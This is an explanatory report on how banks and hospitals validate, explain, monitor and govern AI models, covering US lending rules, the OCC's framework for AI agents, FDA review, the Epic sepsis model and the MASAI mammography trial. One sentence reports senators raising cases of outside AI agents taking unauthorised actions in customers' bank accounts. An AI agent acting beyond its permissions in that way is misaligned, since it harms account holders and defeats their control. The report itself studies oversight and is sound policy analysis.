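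Under the guidance, the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on the validators' place in the organisation. This helps banks that have good validators but no separate validation department. It also makes independence harder to verify, because outsiders can check reporting lines more easily than rigour. The guidance still acknowledges that conflicts of interest can arise between developers and validators.

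A bank may also use a model before validation is complete, for example to meet an urgent business need. SR 26-2 suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in that case. Any launch deadline can look urgent to the manager responsible for it, so the bank should decide in advance who can grant this exception and when it expires.

### Fairness testing under narrower federal rules

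Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination in lending. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race, while disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that disproportionately harms a protected group. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, used to cover both. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from the regulation, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The bureau argued that the Act's wording does not cover effects, and that liability for effects could push lenders to balance their lending by race in ways the Constitution may forbid.

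In the earlier lending example, the model wrongly refused creditworthy people in one group 2.67 times as often as in the other. Under the new rule, such a gap is not discrimination by itself. A neutral criterion breaches the rule only if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. A machine-learning model can find proxies nobody intended, and these now appear to fall outside Regulation B.

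The change took effect on 21 July 2026 and faces a legal challenge (National Law Review, *Interagency Special Purpose Credit Program Statement Rescinded*). The CFPB has also closed every open examination and investigation that relied on disparate impact (Legal 500, *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025*, 2026). Illinois, however, has enacted a disparate impact standard for credit decisions (Ballard Spahr, *Mortgage Banking Update*, 2026). A bank that lends there therefore still has a legal reason to test for disparate impact, and a court could restore the federal standard.

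Some banks may nevertheless test less, because a record of a large gap could help a future claimant, much as a published bias audit could help a rejected job candidate in New York. The words "advantaging or disadvantaging" may also make a bank wary of changing its model specifically to help one group. Removing an input that widens the gap but adds almost nothing to accuracy is safer, because the bank would have good reason to remove it anyway.

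### From score to refusal letter

A lender that refuses a completed application must notify the applicant in writing within 30 days. As Cohen explains in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*, this adverse action notice must either give the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. The reasons must be the principal ones and come from factors the lender actually considered. The lender cannot just cite internal policy or say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation sets no maximum number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help. It also lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short, so a lawful notice may not tell her what to change.

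With a scorecard, the bank can look for the inputs on which the applicant scored furthest below other applicants. The reasons depend on which applicants it compares her with. In this invented example, the pass mark is 100 points.

| Input | Her points | Average for all applicants | Average for applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debts | 20 | 45 | 30 |
| Payment history | 30 | 50 | 48 |
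| Years in job | 10 | 20 | 22 |
| Total | 60 | 115 | 100 |

Compared with all applicants, she is 25 points behind on debts, 20 on payment history and 10 on years in her job, so a letter with two reasons would name debts and payment history. Compared with those who just passed, she is 10, 18 and 12 points behind, so the letter would name payment history and years in her job. The official commentary accepts either comparison. The second is closer to what she needs to know, because it compares her with people who got the loan. A bank that takes its reasons from SHAP values must also choose a comparison population, because the values depend on it.

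The bank must then put the reasons into words, which can introduce another error. *Compliance question of the month* (2026), in the American Bankers Association's *ABA Banking Journal*, discusses a mortgage applicant who was not a permanent resident. She had a strong credit score and sufficient income, but the bank refused her because it could not tell whether the income would continue. The journal advises against giving "insufficient income" or "immigration status" as the reason, because neither was the actual reason, and suggests wording such as "unable to determine continuation or stability of income". An applicant who read "insufficient income" might look for better-paid work when she needed to show the bank that her employment would last.

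The CFPB applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022, according to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, it stated that a lender cannot excuse a missing or vague reason by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. In *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), it told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons do not accurately reflect the decision.

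The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 and lists them under *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the withdrawal did not change the underlying statutes, regulations or official interpretations. A bank with an opaque model still has to give specific and accurate reasons. But the official statement that opacity is no defence is no longer in force, and the CFPB said it would not prioritise enforcing withdrawn guidance, so a lender that gives poor reasons may now think the bureau is less likely to object.

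State law may give refused applicants more rights. From 1 January 2027, Colorado's replacement AI law will require companies to disclose when covered automated technology materially influences a consequential decision, and to send further information within 30 days of an adverse outcome. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that people will also be able to request the personal data behind the decision, correct errors and ask for human review where this is commercially reasonable. A company that refuses a review because of cost will need specific evidence to justify the refusal. If an applicant's file contains someone else's unpaid debt, the right to correct it could be worth more than a better explanation of the score. A federal court order temporarily restricts enforcement of the law.

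### Monitoring, shared weaknesses and bought-in models

Many mortgage defaults happen years after approval, so a bank needs earlier signs that its model has stopped fitting its applicants. A common one is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ* / *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the share of applicants in score band *i* when the bank built the model, and *aᵢ* is the share now. If the low, middle and high bands held 20%, 50% and 30% of applicants then and hold 30%, 50% and 20% now, the index is 0.1 × ln(1.5) + 0 + (−0.1) × ln(0.667), or about 0.08. As a rule of thumb, credit analysts often treat values below 0.1 as little change and values above 0.25 as a major shift.

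The bank also needs to compare early arrears among recent borrowers with the model's predictions, because it cannot tell from the index alone whether the model is right. The index may be high because riskier people are applying, even if the model scores them correctly. It can also stay low when the model is wrong, because payment holidays can change what a missed payment means without changing the scores.

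Under SR 26-2, banks should also consider aggregate risk, which comes from models that depend on one another or share data, assumptions or methods. If a bank's models for approving mortgages, setting credit-card limits and estimating future losses all use the same credit bureau's records, one fault in those records could make the bank lend too much and set aside too little money to cover losses. Validators who review the three models separately could each treat the records as a minor weakness. To find such weaknesses, the bank needs an inventory that lists each model's data sources as well as its owner.

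Banks often buy models from suppliers that keep the code and training data secret. The guidance still expects someone, inside or outside the bank, to validate these models. The bank should learn what it can about the design and development data, then track how well the predictions match outcomes among its own customers. This can show whether the model ranks borrowers correctly, but it may not show why the model refused a particular applicant. If the supplier cannot provide reasons that match the model's calculations, the bank may be unable to use the model lawfully to refuse applicants.

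### Guidance that banks can decline to follow

Under SR 26-2, supervisors give up most of their usual power to criticise a bank for ignoring their guidance. The document says that it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. An examiner who finds an unvalidated mortgage model would therefore have to show one of those problems before criticising the bank.

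The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may find it relevant if they use many models or unusually complex ones. The guidance does not cover simple arithmetic or fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, so it excludes a hand-written rule that rejects everyone with a recent bankruptcy, even if that rule rejects more people than the bank's model does.

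The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also rescinds a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models and the "Model Risk Management" booklet in the OCC's handbook for examiners. The FSI paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the 2021 version of that booklet as a rare example of explicit guidance on explainability. The booklet directed examiners to check whether a model's explainability was appropriate for its use and whether banks considered explainability when they rated a model's risk. SR 26-2 mentions interpretability measures only as one option for validators.

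Generative and agentic AI are outside its scope because the agencies consider them new and rapidly evolving. In April the agencies said they planned to issue a joint request for information "in the near future" on how banks use AI, including these types. There was no sign of the request in the trade press by the end of November 2026. The FDIC has published a separate request about its IT examinations, asking how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of technology from properly controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

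### The OCC's framework for generative AI and agents

On 4 November 2026, the OCC partly filled this gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title follows an executive order under which US agencies now use "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The framework has sixteen components under six pillars, with human controls and cybersecurity each appearing under two pillars. The last column of the table below gives invented questions about an agent that handles loan applications.

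| Pillar | Components | A question an examiner could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Can the agent refuse an applicant or only recommend a refusal? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | Can the bank reverse a wrong refusal before the applicant loses the house? |
| Control | Human controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Does the software hold each refusal until an officer approves it? |
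| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Which executive answers for the agent's decisions? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Can staff process applications if they have to switch the agent off? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Can the bank reconstruct why the agent refused someone last March? |

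The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The OCC rates risk by what could go wrong, how much the bank has delegated to the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how technically sophisticated the system is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

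Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when it classifies a use, along with reversibility, effects on customers and the sensitivity of the data. A bank that cannot explain an agent's refusals could place the agent in a higher tier and supervise it more closely, but it would still lack the explanations. The law firm also notes that AI leaves a bank's legal obligations unchanged, so the same rules on giving reasons apply whether an agent or a scorecard refuses credit.

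The framework covers both approval before an action ("human in the loop") and monitoring ("human on the loop"). A person who monitors an agent needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene.

The framework does not set expectations for banks. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the OCC does not intend it as a required self-assessment. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Two banks could read it closely and reach opposite decisions about whether an agent may refuse people on its own. However, it does give examiners a common list of topics, and banks tend to prepare for the questions they expect examiners to ask.

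Examiners were already asking such questions before it appeared. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times and based on unnamed sources, says the three federal agencies were asking banks what limits they place on agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether the banks can audit the agents' decisions and how they would shut the agents down. In Europe, supervisors were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The questions it reports mainly concern control and robustness, and none is about whether refused applicants receive accurate reasons.

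### Rules in four other jurisdictions

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed other authorities' rules in September 2025. The American row is included for comparison.

| Jurisdiction | Source | What it asks for on explanation |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles (2023) | Model users should understand a model's merits and limits; lack of explainability adds to its complexity rating |
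| Canada | Draft guideline E-23 from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (2023) | Validators should check that relevant stakeholders can understand the model |
| Singapore | Monetary Authority of Singapore's principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency | Customers should be able to ask about AI-driven decisions, appeal against them and request a review |
| European Union | General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | People have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with serious effects |
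| United States | Regulation B | Lenders must give specific principal reasons for a refusal |

The British and Canadian documents mainly address whether the bank understands its own model. Canada has since issued a final version of its guideline, which takes effect in May 2027. The Singaporean principles and the European regulation focus on the customer, and the EU's AI Act will add duties for credit scoring from December 2027. The American rule on refusals is narrower than any of these but unusually concrete. An auditor can compare the reasons in a letter with the model's calculation, whereas "relevant stakeholders can understand the model" leaves room for dispute about who the stakeholders are and how well they need to understand it.

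The rules also differ on models that banks buy from suppliers. SR 11-7 let American banks adjust their validation of these models and rely more on benchmarks and on tests that vary the inputs. Japan accepts that validation may have to rest on the best information available. The United Arab Emirates is much stricter. Its central bank says a third-party model is unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. If a regulator applied that standard literally to large language models, few banks could use them, because even their suppliers do not fully understand how they work.

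### Accepting less explanation for better performance

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it ironic that such guidelines demand the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. A complex model in an important use gets a high risk rating, which brings stricter explanation requirements. A supervisor who enforced these strictly would in effect ban such models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think this could be a real loss, because a more accurate model can help a bank manage its risks, serve customers better and contribute to financial stability.

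They therefore propose that banks set an explainability standard for each use, with a higher one for uses that affect customers or large sums. Banks would normally use several explanation methods, since no single one serves customers, managers and supervisors equally well. A complex model that fell somewhat short of its standard could still qualify if it performed clearly better and the bank added the safeguards described earlier.

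For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest a different safeguard. International rules already set an output floor, under which a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure from a standard calculation. If the standard figure is £100 billion and the bank's own model produces £60 billion, the bank has to use £72.5 billion. For an AI model that nobody can fully explain, supervisors could raise the floor to, say, 85%, and the bank would have to use £85 billion. They could also confine such models to certain kinds of risk. The floor limits how far an error in the model can reduce the bank's required capital, even if nobody finds it.

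This proposal works well for capital because the harm is a quantity that a supervisor can cap. No equivalent limit protects a refused applicant. She bears most of the harm from a refusal she cannot understand or challenge, although the bank gets most of the benefit from better predictions.

In an invented example, 100,000 creditworthy people apply for loans. A readable model wrongly refuses 5,000 of them, but its clear reasons help 30% of those refused to correct an error and get the loan, leaving 3,500 without one. A more accurate but opaque model wrongly refuses only 4,000, but its vaguer reasons help just 5% of them, leaving 3,800 without a loan. If few people contested refusals and clear reasons helped only 10%, the readable model would leave 4,500 without a loan, and the opaque model would be better for applicants too. Which model is better for applicants therefore depends on how often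 explanations lead to corrections, which a bank could measure by tracking what happens after its refusal letters.

Better Markets, an American advocacy group, makes a related objection to the OCC's framework, arguing that it ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). "Ignores" may be too strong, because the framework includes a component on legal compliance and treats explainability as a risk factor. But none of its sixteen components is specifically about fair lending, and it appeared less than four months after disparate impact was removed from Regulation B. An examiner relying on the framework would have no obvious prompt to compare refusal rates between groups.

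A bank could avoid part of this conflict by using both models and refusing an applicant only if both rejected her. It could then give every refused applicant accurate reasons from the readable model, because satisfying that model would have been enough to get the loan. However, the bank would have to lend to some applicants whom the complex model rated too risky, which would lead to more defaults.

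### How well banks understand the AI they use

Half of the financial firms that responded to a survey published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024 said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who cite this result, attribute it to third-party models. The firms assessed themselves, so the true share could be higher, especially if some mistook a supplier's documentation for understanding. The figure also covers AI of every kind, so it does not show how many lenders lacked a full understanding of their credit models. For some tools, such as one that drafts minutes, partial understanding may be adequate.

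Financial firms appear to take the problem seriously. In a 2025 survey by the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, and the accounting firm EY, firms said they raised explainability with their supervisors more often than any other issue. Surveys by European and Singaporean authorities also found firms using several explanation techniques together. None of these surveys tested whether the explanations accurately reflected how the models worked.

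The UK and the industry surveys both predate the recent spread of AI agents, and the newer evidence is less systematic. Michael Woodbridge, a cybersecurity partner at the accounting firm Grant Thornton, told Reuters in October 2026 that banks often adopt AI faster than they can put controls in place, though his firm sells advice on such controls. According to FedScoop, US senators have raised reports of outside AI agents taking unauthorised actions in customers' bank accounts. A bank that has thoroughly validated its own models may still know little about an agent that a customer has connected to her account.

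About 75% of consumers are also concerned that AI could lead to bias or unfair treatment in financial services, and only 8% believe that current laws protect them adequately, according to Consumer Reports figures that Ballard Spahr cites. Their doubts about the law have some basis, because federal protection has narrowed considerably since 2025. The figures provide little evidence about whether any particular bank's model is unfair. Applicants could judge that only if banks published results such as their rates of wrongful refusal and the share of refusals they later reversed.

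## How hospitals and device makers combine the layers

In the United States, a bank can start using a mortgage model without asking a regulator, but the maker of a diagnostic model often needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The hospital then decides whether to buy the model, where to set its threshold and when to stop using it. The FDA and the hospital check different things, and the FDA never reviews a lot of the software hospitals use.

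### Evidence for clearance

The FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI devices by the end of 2025, according to *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an essay in The Regulatory Review by the company founder Michael Craige. The most common route is the 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that its device is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. To test software that flags collapsed lungs on X-rays, the manufacturer typically runs it on stored images and compares its answers with radiologists' diagnoses. The manufacturer reports sensitivity, the share of collapsed lungs that the software flags, and specificity, the share of images without a collapsed lung that it does not flag.

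Such a test can show that the software recognises a collapsed lung, but not that patients recover faster, because a doctor may already have seen the problem. Craige reports that fewer than 2% of the authorised devices had support from randomised trials. He also cites an analysis that found most of the public summaries lacked details of study design, sample size and patient demographics.

A hospital needs the sample size to tell how precise a performance figure is. If a model finds 240 of 300 collapsed lungs, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 75% to 84%. If it finds 24 of 30, the sensitivity is still 80%, but the interval runs from about 63% to 90%.

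### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer may want to retrain its model on newer scans, but a significant change to a device normally requires a new application. Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that the FDA therefore accepts a predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make agreed changes without applying again each time. The current guidance dates from August 2025. Vecchione describes the plan's three parts in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The examples in the table are invented.

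| Part of the plan | What it could say for the X-ray model |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain once a year on images from new types of X-ray machine, but add no new diagnoses |
| Method | Release the new version only if it finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images and no age group loses more than two points |
| Impact assessment | The new version may do worse on old machines, so test those separately |

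The manufacturer must choose its tests before it knows the results, which makes a bad result harder to excuse. But it tests on its own images, so an update could improve average performance and still make the model worse on one hospital's old machine, or shift the scores so that the hospital's threshold produces twice as many alerts. A hospital can guard against this by requiring notice of updates and running each new version silently alongside the old one for a few weeks.

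### Software that escapes device review

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation. To qualify for the exclusion, software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
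3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

The first condition keeps the X-ray model under FDA review, but a program that reads a patient's notes and suggests a diagnosis may not need that review. Craige points out that generative AI assistants and models that hospitals develop themselves often fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction too.

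The guidance, issued in January 2026, replaced a 2022 version that critics said added conditions not found in the statute (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). Under the 2022 version, software that gave only one recommendation usually counted as a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency changed the guidance without asking for public comment (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). A day later, it also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026).

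Under the fourth condition, an explanation can exempt a product from review of its test results. The condition concerns what the manufacturer intends the software to enable, and nobody has to measure whether clinicians review the reasons or then reject bad advice. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians kept following biased models even when heat maps showed irrelevant features. A product could therefore meet the condition and still mislead clinicians.

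Time-critical uses can bring software back under FDA oversight, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. The 2022 guidance listed sepsis-alarm software as an example of a device. Yet hundreds of American hospitals were using a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, years before April 2024, when the FDA authorised its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, made by Prenosis.

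### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model calculated a score from each patient's record every 15 minutes. The researchers compared the scores from before any onset of sepsis with whether the patient later met clinical criteria for it.

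The model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above one without) was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Epic's own documents had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The results below are for an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

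The model detected 33% of the sepsis cases (843 of 2,552), and 12% of its alerts were correct (843 of 6,971). Clinicians had already given antibiotics promptly to all but 183 of the 843 patients, so there were about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. He did not call Epic's own analysis wrong, but said the company's definition, which relied on billing codes, was not the one that matters to patients.

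The model's measured accuracy also depends on when it makes its predictions. Kamran and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), found that its AUC at Michigan fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when they excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures and antibiotics, and a model that uses those orders as inputs can predict sepsis without adding to what the doctor already knows. A validator could have noticed this from a faithful list of the reasons for each alert, because "antibiotics ordered" would have kept appearing.

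The model's performance also varied by location. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model performed worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

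Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. These are much better than the first version's, but the study still found many false alerts and wide variation between institutions. It recommended that each hospital validate the model locally.

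A model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alerts because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, and 70 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. The model raises 56 true alerts and about 140 false ones, so 29% of its alerts are correct. On a ward where 30 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the same model raises 24 true alerts and about 146 false ones, so 14% are correct.

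The second version is also harder to interpret. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first as a regression with fixed weights, which people could have examined if Epic had published them, and the second as a large collection of decision trees. Epic also began training the model on each hospital's own patients and adopted a clinical definition of sepsis, and these changes may have contributed more to the improvement than the extra complexity did.

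### Model cards in health records

From January 2025, a federal rule called HTI-1 gave hospitals some of the facts they needed to judge a model like Epic's. Developers of certified health records had to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied, such as its training data, results on outside data, fairness tests and update schedule. They also had to assess and reduce each tool's risks. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which wrote the rule, advised clinicians in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) to ask their leaders and suppliers to "show me the source attributes!"

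A year after that advice, ONC proposed abolishing these disclosures, often called model cards. In the proposal (Federal Register, 2025), the agency said it had no public evidence "that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at one. It had once estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis models could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now believed such benefits were not appearing. It also cited an executive order against barriers to AI.

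Craige replies that model cards were mainly for the staff who compare and audit products, rather than for bedside clinicians. That is plausible, though he offers no evidence that those staff used them either. The rule had been in force for less than a year, and hospitals have little reason to publish records of who reads model cards, so the lack of public evidence is weak evidence that nobody used them.

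The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, and the California Attorney General (2026) compared model cards to nutrition labels. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the final HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes the model cards and the risk-management duties from 28 December 2026. ONC kept many of the other requirements it had proposed to drop. It may return to AI oversight in its next rule, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

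Developers still have obligations under customer contracts, anti-discrimination law and, for some products, FDA rules, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). A hospital can therefore write the 31 items into its purchase contract. A large hospital group may well get them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer staff to review them.

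### How many hospitals test models locally

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2023 survey data from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of these hospitals got them from the supplier of their health-record system. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with more money or their own model developers were more likely to test.

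ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) gives higher figures for 2024. It reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and that 82% of those evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. The large rise in one year may be partly due to differences in how the two analyses counted evaluations. Hospitals also reported their own practice, so one that tested a single model once could give the same answer as one that tests every model each month.

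In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. It recommends that hospitals set up AI governance, ask suppliers how they tested their products, check for bias, monitor performance, train staff and report safety incidents confidentially. Since the guidance was written while model cards were mandatory, hospitals that follow it will now have to obtain more of the information themselves.

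### On the ward

A nurse who gets a sepsis alert typically sees a score and perhaps the readings that raised it, but not how often alerts are right on her ward, which would help her more in deciding how seriously to take one. *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* describes how the Duke Institute for Health Innovation puts such facts on a short label, which it first made for its own sepsis model. A hospital could write a similar label with its own results and warn staff about patients for whom the model does badly.

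Monitoring a model is harder once staff act on its alerts. Suppose an alarm flags 400 patients, 100 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Nurses respond quickly, and antibiotics prevent 40 of the 100 from meeting the definition of sepsis. The hospital then counts only 60 of the 400 alerts as correct, or 15%, although 25% were. If it retrained the alarm on these records, the alarm would be trained to classify patients like those 40 as low-risk.

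To avoid this, a hospital can have clinicians review a sample of charts and judge whether each alert was reasonable at the time. It can also introduce the alarm on a few wards at a time, in random order, and compare deaths and antibiotic use there with those on wards still waiting for it. Both methods take more work than reading a dashboard, which could lead the hospital to switch off an alarm because the alarm is effective.

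### The wrong target

A hospital can test a model carefully on its own patients and still miss a fault if the test uses the wrong outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found such a fault in a commercial algorithm for choosing patients for extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of its risk score.

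The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, without using race, on the assumption that sicker people's care costs more. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to it. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

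Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The usual checks would not have revealed the problem. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it would have passed a test of accuracy by race. A faithful explanation would have shown that a patient's score was low because her past costs were low, which sounds reasonable. Someone had to ask whether the hospital wanted to help expensive patients or sick ones, which is a governance question. The FDA would probably not have asked it, since the algorithm allocated places on a programme and did not diagnose anyone.

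The remedy was fairly simple once the researchers had found the cause. They worked with the manufacturer to make the algorithm predict a combination of cost and health instead, which reduced the measured bias by 84% in a national dataset. They could do this because they had the algorithm's inputs, its outputs and patients' health records, which outside researchers rarely get.

### A trial with patients' outcomes

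The Swedish MASAI trial tested how a clinic's use of AI affects patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

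The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Radiologists missed some of these cancers, so a drop in their number is better evidence than a rise in detections, which may include slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
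| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI was not much worse, with a limit of 20% more interval cancers. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). News reports said that AI had cut interval cancers by 12%, but the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of 18%, which is just inside the limit. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (*p* = 0.031, as epocrates reports), and AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

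Radiologists in the AI group could also see marks on suspicious areas. The trial tested the scores, the marks and the new division of work as one package, so it does not show whether the marks helped. Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that the trial used one version of one product, Transpara 1.7.0. All the women were in Sweden. A clinic elsewhere would still need local tests, although it would start from much stronger evidence than a 510(k) summary usually provides. Britain is running its own trial with about 700,000 women.

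### Validation or explanation?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* that hospitals should rely on thorough validation rather than demand an explanation of each output. If a heat map for pneumonia highlights part of a lung, the doctor still has to guess whether the model responded to fluid in the lung, the edge of the heart or a texture the X-ray machine produced. People tend to assume that the model responded to what they would have looked for, so the map reassures the doctor without good reason. She also cannot tell whether an odd-looking map means that the diagnosis is wrong or that the mapping technique failed.

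They also compare models with drugs. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they help. The MASAI trial provides similar evidence for a model whose workings nobody can interpret.

Explanations can find errors that validation misses. In the COVID-19 study by DeGrave and colleagues, heat maps revealed a shortcut that tests at other hospitals had missed. This is consistent with the position of Ghassemi and colleagues, who object to using one map to justify one diagnosis but still recommend explanation methods to developers and auditors who look for patterns over many cases.

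Another objection is that a model's overall record gives patients nothing specific to dispute when they want to challenge a decision. A model that is right for 95% of patients may still be wrong for a particular one. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue that patients need to be able to contest how a system used their data, its possible biases, how well it performs, and how the work was divided between the system and the doctor. The last three depend on test results and hospital records rather than on the reasons for a particular output, but the first requires information about the patient's own case. For example, a patient who learns that the model used a blood result from someone else's file can prove the mistake.

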